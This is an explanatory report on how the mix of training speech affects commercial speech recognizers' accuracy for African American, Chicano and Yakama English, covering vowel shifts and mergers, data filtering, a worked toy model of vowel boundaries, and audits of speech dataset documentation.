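# Accent and dialect coverage in the training data of commercial speech recognizers, and what audits of public datasets show

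## How speech recognizers work and how vowels differ between varieties of English

Automatic speech recognition uses a computer to convert recorded speech into text. People use it for captions, dictation, meeting transcripts and voice assistants, and companies including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and ElevenLabs sell it as a service. Developers train a recognizer on recordings paired with transcripts, so it tends to work best on speech that resembles those recordings. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note that regional and ethnic dialects can be "quite difficult to recognize" for a system whose training speakers all used standard dialects. A training set's coverage of a pronunciation is how much speech with that pronunciation it contains, relative to how much a recognizer needs to transcribe it reliably. Many of the differences in pronunciation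 between varieties of English are in the vowels.

### From sound to text

A speech recognizer first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and measures how much energy each slice has in each band of frequencies. Whisper, a recognizer from OpenAI, uses slices of 25 milliseconds and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds. A word in English conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds on average, so the recognizer has to turn roughly 25 rows of numbers into a few letters.

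From the 1990s until well into the 2010s, most recognizers turned speech into text with three separate parts. An acoustic model gave the probability of each slice of audio given each speech sound of English. A pronunciation dictionary listed the sounds in each word. A language model, built from text, gave the probability of each string of words. The recognizer looked for the string of words W with the highest value of P(X | W) × P(W), where X is the audio. The acoustic model and the dictionary supplied the first term, and the language model supplied the second.

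Many Americans say "pen" with the vowel of "pin". The acoustic model then scores the sounds p-ih-n highest, and the dictionary lists them only under "pin". In "sign it with a pen", the language model can still correct the error because the other words make "pen" more likely. A list of unrelated words provides no such context, so the output is "pin". An engineer could fix this by adding a second pronunciation of "pen" to the dictionary. In *Uneven success*, a lecture on racial bias in speech recognition, the linguist Alicia Beckford Wassink (2021) described work at the University of Washington on this kind of fix, a pronunciation model with 15 dialect features built in.

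Newer recognizers combine the parts into one neural network, which developers train end to end, from sound to text, against a single measure of error. According to *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), one reason for the switch is that tuning the older parts one at a time cannot guarantee the best overall result. By then, single networks had beaten the older design in industry as well as in academic tests. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) described them as the prominent approach.

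In one common arrangement an encoder turns the slices into vectors that summarize the sound, and a decoder produces the text a piece at a time. The probability of a text y₁ … yₙ given the sound X is then

p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

The decoder predicts each piece of text from the preceding text as well as the sound, so during training it learns which word sequences are likely. The network therefore contains a language model.

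Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) does not use a decoder. A CTC network outputs a letter or a blank for each slice of audio, and software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. The string "d i i n n _ n e r r" becomes "dinner", but without the blank between the n's it would become "diner". The network does not learn a language model because its choice for one slice does not depend on the letters chosen for the others. Developers usually add a language model when they turn the network's output into text.

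*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) sorts nine open models into three generations by their use of a language model. The oldest is a CTC encoder with no language model. The second is Whisper, whose decoder learned an implicit one from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The newest models feed the encoder's output into a large language model pretrained on text. More knowledge of text should help a model recognize a "pen" that sounds like "pin", at least where the sentence makes the meaning clear. In principle, it can also make the model replace a correct but unlikely word with a likelier one.

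Accent coverage matters more with end-to-end training, because an end-to-end network has no pronunciation dictionary that developers can correct. It learns the links between vowels and spellings from the recordings. To have the second pronunciation of "pen" recognized from its sound, a developer needs recordings of people who say it that way.

As far as companies disclose their designs, current commercial systems are of this newer kind. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1 pairs an audio encoder with a text decoder, according to The Letter Two's *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Transcribe-1 Speech-to-Text Model That Tops Whisper, GPT, Gemini Flash* (2026). Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* calls Google's latest recognizer "generative", which suggests but does not confirm that it has a decoder. Other vendors disclose less. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which compares 86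 systems in a ranking updated to March 2026, lists an encoder and a decoder for each open model but leaves both columns blank for products from Zoom, ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI, Google, Speechmatics and Rev AI. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) also lists the architecture and training of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 as undisclosed.

Open models are the best available guide to how closed ones are probably built. On short English recordings, the most accurate open models combine an encoder with a decoder, which is often a large language model. The best commercial entry scores almost the same as the best open one. Encoder-only designs are still used where speed matters. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) reports a CTC model only 0.7% behind the leader in accuracy.

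### Counting the errors

The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER). It is the number of words the recognizer substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), divided by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Take a speaker who says "my pen fell off the desk today" and a recognizer whose output is "my pin fell off of the desk". Scoring software lines up the two strings in the way that needs the fewest edits:

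| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | my | pen | fell | off | – | the | desk | today |
| Output | my | pin | fell | off | of | the | desk | – |
| Error | | S | | | I | | | D |

The transcript has three errors and the speaker said seven words, so the WER is 3/7, or about 43%. Because inserted words count as errors, the WER can exceed 100%.

Word error rate gives every word the same weight. Writing "pin" for "pen" counts as much as inserting a stray "of", although only the first is likely to mislead a reader. Scores also depend on how evaluators standardize the text before counting errors. They usually remove fillers such as "uh", treat "I'm" and "I am" as equal, and unify British and American spellings. Two studies with different rules can get different rates from the same transcript.

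Speaking style also affects error rates a great deal. Jurafsky and Martin give rough error rates for strong systems from around 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clean audiobooks, 5.8% on phone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members and 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers. The last figure is more than eleven times the first, but much of that gap could come from the difference between reading aloud and talking. The family phone calls are a fairer comparison with the interviews, although the topics and recording conditions still differ.

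### Formants, mergers and shifts

Vowels sound different from one another mostly because the mouth and throat resonate differently. Wassink (2020), in the talk *Uneven success*, defines a formant as a concentration of acoustic energy around a particular frequency. Phoneticians describe vowels mainly by the two lowest formants. The first, F1, rises as the tongue drops and the jaw opens, so it is higher in "bat" than in "beat". The second, F2, rises as the tongue moves forward, so it is low in a traditional "boot" and high in "beat". The match with tongue position is approximate because other movements, such as rounding the lips, also change F2.

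In 1952 a Bell Labs machine recognized the ten spoken digits with 97% to 99% accuracy using only two formants, F1 and F2. It compared a single speaker's digits with stored patterns of that speaker's own voice.

A vowel's F2 varies with the speaker's anatomy and dialect, and a recognizer has to handle both kinds of variation at once. *Visual Speech Perception Cues Constrain Patterns of Articulatory Variation and Sound Change* cites an older study of General American in which the vowel of "cot" had an average F2 of 1,220 hertz for women and 1,090 for men. Around the Great Lakes, the average is above 1,450 hertz.

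A merger is the loss of a distinction between two vowels. Many Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, or "pin" and "pen". Some merge the vowels of "feel" and "fill", or of "fool" and "full", before an l.

In a vowel shift, the pronunciation of several vowels changes but the vowels stay distinct. The standard example is the Northern Cities Shift, around the Great Lakes. The vowel of "bat" rises, in some speakers as high as the vowel of "bit". The vowel of "cot" moves forward into the space left by "bat", and then the vowel of "caught" moves to where "cot" was. A listener from elsewhere may hear a Great Lakes speaker's "caught" as "cot", even though the speaker pronounces the two words differently.

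Vowel shifts and mergers pose different problems for a recognizer. Shifted vowels still distinguish words, so a network trained on enough shifted speech can learn the new position of each vowel. When two vowels have fully merged, a recognizer can tell the affected words apart only from the surrounding words, however much merged speech the training set contains. Errors can also occur when a speaker keeps a distinction that most of the training speakers have lost. The recognizer then cannot use the difference between "cot" and "caught", and it may mistake the less familiar vowel for the one in some other word. In an example from Wassink's 2021 lecture, a recognizer transcribed an African American speaker's "dawn" as "done".

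### The vowels of three groups of varieties

African American English is the set of English varieties associated with African American communities. In one of its best-known patterns, many speakers pronounce the short front vowels of "bit", "bet" and "bat" with a higher tongue. *A Tale of Two Cities*, a study of fourteen young women from the African American communities of Durham and Chapel Hill in North Carolina, notes that white speakers in the same region are lowering these vowels. Because the two groups' vowels are moving in opposite directions, an African American speaker's "bat" may come close to a white speaker's "bet".

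The merger of "pin" and "pen" is another common feature of African American English, according to *The role of African Americans in Philadelphia sound change*, though speakers of other varieties have it too. The vowel in "time" also differs. In mainstream US English, the prestige variety and the norm for most recognizers, it starts near "ah" and glides toward "ee". Many speakers of African American English use a single long vowel instead, roughly "tahm". *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and specifies that the single vowel occurs before voiced consonants such as m and d. The paper also describes speakers of African American English as often keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct, but it calls the merger of the two "variable", meaning that some speakers have it.

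These pronunciations vary by region. The best data on regional differences concern r after a vowel, as in "car", which some speakers reduce to a vowel-like sound. *The role of African Americans in Philadelphia sound change* reviews studies that found African American adolescents in New York City did this 98% to 100% of the time. In Philadelphia, where white speakers pronounce their r's, the rate among core speakers of the dialect reached only 71%. In St. Louis, the r changes the vowel before it, so that "there" rhymes with "her", as in the rapper Chingy's "Right Thurr". A training set with many African American speakers from one city could therefore cover speakers from another poorly.

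The amount of dialect in a recording also depends on what the speaker was doing. In a 2020 talk, Wassink ranked casual conversation as the task with the most dialect forms, ahead of reading aloud. Many public speech datasets consist of read sentences, so they may contain few dialect forms even from speakers who use their dialect every day.

Chicano English covers varieties native to Mexican American communities. Across much of the western United States, the vowel in "boot" has moved forward in the mouth, which raises its F2. *Contact, Change and Social Networks* (2024) cites earlier studies in which Chicanx and Yakama speakers in Washington State did not show this fronting, while a 2019 study found that women of color in Oregon did. The Washington result should not be generalized to Chicano English in Los Angeles or Texas. *Contact, Change and Social Networks* also objects to asking whether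 a group has joined the majority's sound change, because the question treats the majority as the standard and may miss the group's own patterns.

Yakama English is the English of the Yakama community in Washington State, whose heritage language is Ichishkíin, also known as Sahaptin. The University of Washington's *Yakama English…holding on to its heritage* draws on recordings that community members made between 2012 and 2019. It reports that the "uh" vowel is higher and more central than in mainstream Washington speech, so "Columbia" sounds a little like "col-IHM-bia". The last vowel of "away" keeps one quality, whereas most Americans glide toward "ee". On a formant plot, the vowels form a shape similar to that of Ichishkíin, although Yakama English has more vowels. These features began as carry-over from Ichishkíin, and later generations kept them as part of their English.

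### Group labels and dialects

Studies of recognizers often report results by race or ethnicity, which are social categories rather than linguistic ones. A dialect is a system of sounds, grammar and words, and an accent is the part of it that concerns pronunciation. People in one ethnic group can speak different dialects, and many speak more than one. *From English to “Englishes”*, an article on health communication, warns that African American English does not define all African American speech. An individual may use some or none of its features, along with features of other varieties. Age, gender and education all affect which features a person uses.

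Researchers need a basis for assigning speakers to samples. Wassink considered how speakers identified themselves, their social networks, and how long they had spent in the community, and she cautioned that appearance does not establish a person's ethnicity or dialect. Speech may still vary a good deal within carefully chosen groups. If an African American sample includes many people who use few dialect features, its average error rate will probably understate the error rate for speakers who use more. Some researchers measure the speech directly by its dialect density, which is the number of dialect features divided by the number of words.

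Chicano English is a native dialect that children grow up speaking, and some of its speakers know little Spanish. It is easy to confuse with the English of people who learned Spanish first, which carries over sounds from Spanish. The Chicanx and Yakama speakers whom Scott and colleagues recorded were all native speakers of English. A company could collect hundreds of hours of speech from Spanish speakers learning English, label it "Hispanic accent" and still have very little Chicano English.

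### What outsiders can observe

Measuring coverage directly would require an inventory of the training speech showing who the speakers were, where they grew up and how they pronounced vowels like these. Companies seldom publish one. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026), from September, advertises reliable transcription "across accents" but doesn't describe the training recordings or the people in them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026), from April, makes a similar claim about accents and dialects and also omits this information. OpenAI released the Whisper models but kept their training data private.

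An audit of a public dataset can show whose speech it contains, but not whether a company used the dataset or what private recordings the company added. Anyone can play known speech to a finished product and count the errors by group, but the counts don't show whether the errors come from thin coverage of a group in the training data or from something else, such as noisy recordings or unusual vocabulary. Matching the errors to particular vowels can make some causes more likely, but it doesn't rule out the others. Experiments that add or remove training speech come closest to isolating the cause, but researchers can run them only on models they can retrain, which rarely include commercial products.

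## How the mix of training speech decides which vowels are recognized

Developers assemble training speech by choosing a source, finding speakers or recordings, discarding material that looks faulty and pairing the rest with text. Any of these steps can unintentionally reduce the share of speech from a particular variety of English. Dataset and model papers describe the steps in detail, but they rarely report how much speech of each variety was present before and after them. The effect on a particular dialect is therefore mostly a hypothesis.

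### From the speaker to the training set

Training speech usually has to come from recordings that someone has already transcribed. *GigaSpeech* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2021) lists the main English corpora of the time: 80 hours of narrated newspaper articles, 1,000 hours of audiobooks, 452 hours of TED talks, 5,000 hours of company earnings calls and just under 2,000 hours of telephone conversation. Most of this is reading aloud or formal speaking, so it probably contains few dialect forms. The GigaSpeech corpus added 10,000 hours from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube. Its developers searched for podcasts and videos in 24 topic categories, such as crime, gaming and religion, and took only podcast episodes with manual transcripts and videos with human-made captions.

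OpenAI built Whisper's training set on the same principle at a much larger scale, collecting audio that already had a transcript on the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Neither dataset can include a podcast in African American English that was never captioned. Captioning takes time or money, so it's a reasonable guess that dialect speakers' recordings have captions less often, but neither paper measures this.

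Web audio probably still covers a broader range of speech than the older corpora. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a Whisper-style recognizer with open data, training one version on academic datasets and another on web audio. The web version made fewer errors across two difficult test sets, one of which was CORAAL, a corpus of speech from African American communities.

Other datasets recruit speakers. Mozilla's Common Voice asks volunteers to read sentences into their own microphones, so it misses people who never hear of the project. According to *Connecting the Dots* (2026), the 2021 English release contained 2,015 hours of validated speech from more than 75,000 people, only some of whom gave their accent. Developers can rebalance the recordings by accent only for the volunteers who did.

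Unwillingness to take part is probably not the main obstacle. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States, recruited partly through flyers in laundromats, churches and community centers. Of the 212 people who answered the question, 75.5% said they would give voice samples to improve recognition and another 17.9% said they might. These people had already agreed to join a study of speech technology, so willingness in their communities is presumably lower.

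### What the filters discard

Web audio then goes through automatic filters, including one that checks the language. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI ran a language detector on each recording and used the recording for speech recognition only if the detected language matched the language of the transcript. If the transcript was English and the detector chose another language, they moved the recording into the training data for translation. If the detector mistook English speech for Malay, the model would therefore have trained on it as Malay to be translated into English. Ngo and colleagues kept a recording only if their software labeled both the audio and the transcript as English.

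There is some reason to worry about this filter. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Whisper correctly identified Midwestern English as English 100% of the time, but Malaysian-accented English only 61.4% of the time. The paper tested the finished model, not the detectors that selected its training data. It would also be a mistake to apply the Malaysian figure to African American, Chicano or Yakama English, which may be much easier for a detector to identify as English.

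Another filter compares each caption with the output of an existing recognizer and discards the recording if the two differ too much. Bad captions are common on the web, so this works well on average. When Ngo and colleagues used this filter, it removed 54.8% of their hours of recordings and cut the average word error rate of their smallest model from 37.2% to 20.7%. But the filter can also discard correctly captioned speech that the existing recognizer handles badly.

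Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, give an example from 90,000 hours of captioned Japanese in which the caption was correct and the recognizer was wrong. In translation, the speaker mentioned a lightly grilled sardine, and the recognizer wrote "starting" instead of "sardine". A strict filter would discard this recording.

How much dialect speech is at risk of exclusion depends on the threshold. For podcasts and YouTube, GigaSpeech's full training set allows a mismatch of 4%, so a single differing word is enough to exclude any segment shorter than 25 words. The limit is zero for audiobooks and for all the smaller training sets. The recognizer starts from the caption and departs from it only where other words fit the sound better, which should protect many dialect pronunciations. Ngo and colleagues set far looser limits,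 50% for a whole document and 70% for a segment, which an unusual vowel or two would not reach.

Matsuura and Mimura tested a range of thresholds and found that accuracy improved most when they allowed 20% to 40% of characters to mismatch, and little when they allowed 10% or less. They had warned that strict filtering could remove hard but correctly captioned speech and bias the training set toward easy speech. The result fits that warning, although the strictly filtered sets were also smaller, which could explain it too. The paper doesn't report results by dialect.

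Some developers have tried to avoid discarding usable speech. Chen and colleagues noticed that captioners often leave out "uh", "and" and repeated words. They wrote that discarding all segments with such omissions would "fundamentally limit the diversity of the corpus", so for the full training set they let software restore the missing words to the captions. They describe no similar allowance for dialect grammar or pronunciation. At OpenAI, Radford and colleagues ranked audio sources by error rate and size, then inspected the worst by hand before removing any. A person can tell an unfamiliar accent from a misplaced caption, at least when listening for the difference.

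Developers still use existing recognizers to filter training speech. In *From 2.1M Hours of Raw Broadcast Audio to Finnish Speech SSL*, Getman, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) cut 2.1 million hours of Finnish broadcasts to 471,000. They had no captions for the broadcasts, so in the last step they kept a segment only if an existing recognizer gave its own output an average probability of about 90% per character. On colloquial Finnish, the resulting model did about as well as an earlier one trained mostly on clean talk radio; the smallest versions had error rates of 22.28% and 22.27%, respectively. This is only mild evidence against a large loss of informal speech, because the developers had also trained the model on transcribed colloquial recordings before the test and did not separate the results by regional dialect.

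Removing recordings with duplicate transcripts can also narrow the range of accents. Getman and colleagues kept one recording for each distinct transcript, which they acknowledge may reduce acoustic variety when different speakers say the same phrase. For example, if a hundred people say "thank you very much", only one of their recordings is kept.

Even a moderate difference in how often recordings survive can change a variety's share a good deal. Suppose that a variety makes up 10% of the collected speech, and that the filters keep 30% of its segments and 60% of everyone else's. Its share of the training set is then

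(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 5%

These survival rates are invented. None of the papers above reports real ones for a dialect of English.

### What transcribers change

Transcribers have to decide how closely to follow the speaker. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, a 2021 Google paper by Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, says that whether "wanna" should become "want to" depends on the product. In captions, for example, leaving out repetitions and fillers is considered desirable. A captioner might likewise change "she be working", which describes a habit in African American English, to "she is working". The recognizer would then learn to replace the dialect form, unless a filter for mismatches between audio and transcript discarded the segment.

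For vowels alone, standard spelling does no harm. If a speaker pronounces "pen" like "pin", the recognizer needs the label "pen" to learn that pronunciation. The label will be wrong if a transcriber from elsewhere mishears the vowel and writes "pin". How often transcribers write each label in large training sets is unknown.

### What customers' recordings miss

Companies can also train on recordings they already hold. Matsuura and Mimura name internal speech archives, along with the internet, as a typical source of loosely labeled training speech. Recordings from a voice product could improve coverage of accents and dialects, because its customers may speak many varieties. But they capture how people talk to a machine, which may differ from how they talk to each other, and they leave out people who have given up on using the product.

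In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues asked 30 African American users of voice technology to keep a diary for two weeks. Twenty-eight (93%) reported changing the way they talk to get better results. Fifteen of the 28 agreed that they needed to do so because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, and nine disagreed. The 93% rate should not be generalized, because the researchers had selected people who already experienced errors and blamed those errors on the way they speak.

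Liang and Wassink studied 215 regular users of voice technology who identified as speakers of underrepresented dialects, in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson, between 2023 and 2025. They did not select people for reporting errors. When a system failed to recognize them, 82.8% of participants repeated themselves. In Atlanta, 58.1% said they changed the way they speak or switched to another variety. At the other sites, where the options were more detailed, 71.3% slowed down, 66.7% enunciated more and 59.7% chose different words. One Gulf Coast participant said, "I put on my white voice when I use it".

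Of the sample, 49.8% also chose "stop using technology", including 20 of the 25 people in Tucson. The paper describes this as complete discontinuation, which may be too strong. The questionnaire, reprinted in Liang's (2026) dissertation *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, worded the option as "I just stop using it" in a list of ways to deal with a failure. Some people may have meant that they switched to typing. The survey also lacked a random sample and a comparison group of mainstream speakers, who repeat themselves to machines too.

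A company that trains on such recordings probably gets less everyday dialect than its customers speak. It is less clear whether the vowels change. Mengesha and colleagues cite an experiment in which speakers lengthened their vowels after a recognizer made an error, but they point out that vowel length isn't a regional dialect feature. They call for research on which dialect features people change. A customer who speaks slowly and loudly but keeps the same vowel positions still supplies useful training speech.

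### Why training favors the common pronunciation

Training adjusts a network to raise the probability it gives to the correct text, averaged over all the training speech. If a minority variety makes up a share m of that speech, the quantity to minimize is

average loss = (1 − m) × majority loss + m × minority loss

If the minority's share of the training speech, m, is 5%, the majority's loss has 19 times the weight of the minority's in the average loss. A change that slightly lowers the majority's loss will therefore lower the average even if it raises the minority's loss by almost 19 times as much.

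Developers can repeat the problem when they choose between finished systems by average error rate. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of conversational English from India, Indonesia and Latin America, describes commercial recognizers as optimized for aggregate word error rate. Aksënova and colleagues illustrate how an aggregate can hide differences between groups, using two hypothetical systems and three groups of speakers who make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population. Both systems have an average error rate of 10%, weighted by group size. The first has error rates of 6.5%, 13.9% and 19.3% for the three groups, and the second has rates of 8.9%, 11.4% and 12.4%.

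An invented example makes the effect on vowels concrete. Suppose a recognizer has to tell "bet" from "bat" using only F1, the first formant. Both words are equally common, and each group's pronunciations of a word form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 hertz around these centers:

| | "bet" | "bat" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 600 Hz | 750 Hz |
| Minority | 520 Hz | 640 Hz |

The minority's vowels are raised, like those of many speakers of African American English, but the numbers here are not measurements.

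When the training data contains only majority speech, the best boundary is halfway between the centers of the two curves, at 675 Hz, because the curves have the same width. The recognizer outputs "bat" for anything above it. The boundary is 75 Hz, or 1.5 standard deviations, from each center. About 7% of each bell curve lies past the boundary, so the recognizer gets about 7% of majority speakers' utterances of each word wrong.

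The minority's "bat" is centered on 640 Hz, 35 Hz (0.7 standard deviations) below the boundary. About 76% of a bell curve lies below a point 0.7 standard deviations above its center, so the recognizer outputs "bet" for about 76% of the minority's "bat". It makes almost no errors on the minority's "bet", because that vowel is far below the boundary.

Now add minority speech. The boundary with the lowest average error is the frequency t at which "bet" and "bat" are equally likely in the mixed training set. If f is the bell curve, t solves

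(1 − m) f(t − 600) + m f(t − 520) = (1 − m) f(t − 750) + m f(t − 640)

There is no neat formula for t, but a computer finds it quickly:

| Training speech | Boundary | Minority "bat" taken for "bet" | Majority "bet" taken for "bat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 675 Hz | 76% | 7% |
| 5% minority | 673 Hz | 74% | 7% |
| 20% minority | 664 Hz | 68% | 10% |
| 50% minority | 625 Hz | 38% | 31% |
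| Both, and the model infers the variety | 675 Hz and 580 Hz | 12% | 7% |

A 5% share moves the boundary by only about 2 Hz. Moving it to 625 Hz would halve the minority's "bat" errors but raise the average error over all speakers and both words from about 8% to 16%, so training that minimizes the average error will not move it that far.

With equal shares, the boundary moves to 625 Hz, and the majority's overall error rate rises from 7% to 16%. Its errors on "bet" rise from 7% to 31%, while its errors on "bat" nearly disappear. As long as the recognizer uses a single boundary for everyone, changing the mix mostly moves errors from one group to the other.

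The last row of the table shows that this trade-off disappears if the model can identify the speaker's variety. It can then use a boundary of 675 Hz for the majority and 580 Hz, the midpoint between 520 and 640, for the minority. The minority's vowel centers are 60 Hz, or 1.2 standard deviations, from their boundary, which gives an error rate of about 12%. The majority's error rate stays at 7%. The remaining difference arises because the invented vowels are 120 Hz apart for the minority and 150 Hz apart for the majority.

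A real network could infer the variety from the speaker's other words. Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, which usually contain many other vowels. A one-word command provides much less evidence, and the 12% figure is based on the assumption that the network always identifies the variety correctly.

Such a model still needs minority speech to learn where the other boundary belongs, but the amount of that speech matters more than its share. A five percent share is 500 hours in a 10,000-hour dataset, which may well be enough, but only 5 hours in a 100-hour dataset.

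In the same example, a mismatch filter could make things worse. Suppose developers check captions with the majority-only recognizer and discard every recording of "bat" that it transcribes as "bet". Only the 24% of minority recordings with an F1 above 675 Hz would remain, and their average F1 would be about 705 Hz, compared with 640 Hz for all the minority recordings. The next model would be trained on less minority speech, and the F1 of the vowel in that speech would be too high on average. Real filters compare whole segments and allow some mismatch, so the distortion should be smaller.

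### Shifts and mergers as learning problems

The minority's vowels in the example are shifted, but those in "bet" and "bat" are still 120 Hz apart, so more data can fix most of the problem.

Now suppose that the minority has merged two vowels completely, so that "pin" and "pen" have the same bell curve. Wherever the boundary goes, the share of "pin" on the wrong side and the share of "pen" on the wrong side add up to 100%. If the words are equally common, half of the answers are wrong. Neither more merged speech nor perfect knowledge of the speaker's variety would change this. (A partial merger leaves some difference in the sound, and more data could help the model use it.)

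That leaves the surrounding words. To a good approximation, the recognizer multiplies two sets of odds:

odds of "pen" over "pin" = odds from the sound × odds from the context

A recognizer trained only on speakers who pronounce "pin" and "pen" with different vowels can get the word wrong when a speaker who merges them says "sign it with a pen". If the sound favors "pin" by 50 to 1 and the context favors "pen" by 20 to 1, the combined odds favor "pin" by 2.5 to 1, and the recognizer outputs "pin". After training on enough merged speech, a model that recognizes the variety learns that this vowel before an n is not evidence for either word. The odds from the sound become even, so the combined odds favor "pen" by 20 to 1, and the model outputs "pen".

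Recordings of speakers who merge two vowels, such as those in "pin" and "pen", are worth collecting because they teach the model when to rely on context. They can't restore the lost distinction, so they don't help when either word would fit, as in "I found a pen on the floor".

### What the account predicts and what could defeat it

If errors come from poor vowel coverage, some confusions should be much more common than their reverse. In the example, the recognizer often transcribes the minority's "bat" as "bet" but almost never transcribes its "bet" as "bat". Errors should cluster where one group's vowel sounds like a different vowel in another group's speech, and they should be rare where a shifted vowel doesn't overlap with any other. Researchers can check this by sorting transcription errors by vowel. If a group's error rate is just as high on words that everyone pronounces alike, noisy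 recordings or unfamiliar vocabulary are more likely causes.

The account also predicts that adding speech from the affected variety will reduce errors from shifts much more than errors from full mergers. Experiments that alter the training data can test this. Both kinds of error should be more common in short commands and isolated words than in long recordings, because a short recording gives the recognizer little information about the speaker's variety or the topic.

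Sentence context could weaken the link between coverage and errors even for shifted vowels. During training, Radford and colleagues sometimes gave Whisper's decoder the transcript of the preceding audio, in the hope that it would learn to resolve ambiguous sounds. In the example, when a minority speaker says "bat" at exactly 640 Hz, the majority-trained model favors "bet" by odds of about 8 to 1. The context in "He swung the bat" easily outweighs those odds, but the context in "I lost the bat" probably doesn't. A recognizer with a strong language model could therefore do well on ordinary sentences despite poor coverage of a vowel, so a low word error rate on those sentences is weak evidence that the training set contained the pronunciation.

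Larger models might also help, since they have more capacity to learn separate boundaries for separate varieties. The open models of Ngo and colleagues allow a rough check, because the main versions used similar training data at every size. The largest has about 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Its word error rate on CORAAL was 18.7%, compared with 25.7% for the smallest, a relative drop of 27%. The drops were 31% and 32% on two sets of telephone conversations, CallHome and Switchboard, and 49% on clean audiobooks.

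Size clearly helped on the African American speech, but no more than elsewhere, and the last doubling brought no further gain on CORAAL. The test sets differ in topic and recording quality, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of dialect. In 2026, *Connecting the Dots* still describes the gaps between standard and minority varieties of English as "enduring".

More hours of the same mixture may not reduce errors much either. When Ngo and colleagues increased the distinct audio available to a small model from about 50,000 hours to 1 million, its average error on short recordings fell by only 2.1 percentage points. They suggest that the model may have been too small to benefit.

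A network can learn a pronunciation from other people who share it. If speakers from another region also had a "bat" near 640 Hz, their recordings could teach the model to accept the minority's vowel, so a dataset with few minority speakers might still cover them well. But recordings of speakers whose "bet" is near 640 Hz would raise the model's shared boundary between the two vowels, and it could then mistake the minority's "bat" for "bet". In Durham and Chapel Hill, the short front vowels of African American and white speakers are moving in opposite directions, so more recordings of white speakers could make recognition of African American speakers worse. Counting hours by region or ethnic label would not reveal either effect.

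## What dataset documents and companies disclose about the speakers

The easiest way to learn whose speech a dataset contains is to read what its creators published about it. In a documentation audit, researchers choose some datasets, fix a list of questions, and search each dataset's paper, web pages and metadata files for answers. They don't play any recordings, so a small team can get through many datasets. But they only learn what the creators wrote down, and a dataset could contain plenty of Chicano English that no document mentions.

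### Which datasets the auditors chose

The results depend a good deal on the choice of datasets. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the docs*, searched the web for voice and speech datasets and picked nine that differed in purpose, origin and type of speech. Because they selected for variety, their counts can't be used to estimate percentages for speech datasets in general. The nine include Mozilla's Common Voice, the audiobook corpus LibriSpeech, a dataset with a single speaker and one in African languages. Only five are for recognizing English.

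For *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023), Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues searched three public repositories for the word "speech" and found 432 datasets. Removing duplicates and entries in the wrong category left 220. They drew a random sample of 100 and noted, among other things, whether each dataset included different accents or dialects and how it classified them.

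In *Sound Check*, Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) listed every dataset used for training or evaluation in about 150 papers on audio models, all posted between May 2023 and May 2024. They stopped when further papers turned up few new ones. They found 175 datasets: 80 of speech, 61 of music, 31 of other sounds, and 3 of music and speech together. Much of the paper is about copyright and offensive language across all these kinds of audio and has no bearing on accents.

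The 80 speech datasets total 573,522 hours, but 87% of that comes from two of them, one with 400,000 hours from the European Parliament and the other with 100,000 hours of Spotify podcasts. The median dataset has 59 hours. Of the 59 papers on speech, 35 referred to LibriVox, a volunteer audiobook project, or to datasets derived from it. So a lot of speech research seems to rely on people reading old books aloud, and speakers tend to use few dialect forms when they read aloud. However, this sample of papers is an imperfect guide to recognizers because it also includes papers on generating speech.

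### What the documents record

Reid and Williams checked each dataset for 43 items in seven categories: the dataset's identity, purpose, creation, technical properties, speakers and speech, later uses, and risks and limitations. The table shows a selection of these items, and its counts include documents that only imply the answer.

| Item | Documents that record it (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Hours of speech | 9 |
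| Speakers' gender | 8 |
| Speakers' accent | 2 |
| Speakers' age | 1 |
| Speakers' nationality | 1 |
| Speakers' language background | 0 |
| Dialect | 0 |
| Phonetic variation | 0 |
| Biases in the dataset | 0 |

These documents list how much speech each dataset holds, but not whether it includes speakers who pronounce "pen" like "pin". Only Common Voice and the Free Spoken Digit Dataset include accent information, and the second contains only the names of the ten digits, none of which has the vowel of "bat".

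Some of the gaps are harmless, such as a missing accent breakdown for a dataset with one speaker. But of the five datasets for recognizing English, three record no accents and none of the five records dialect.

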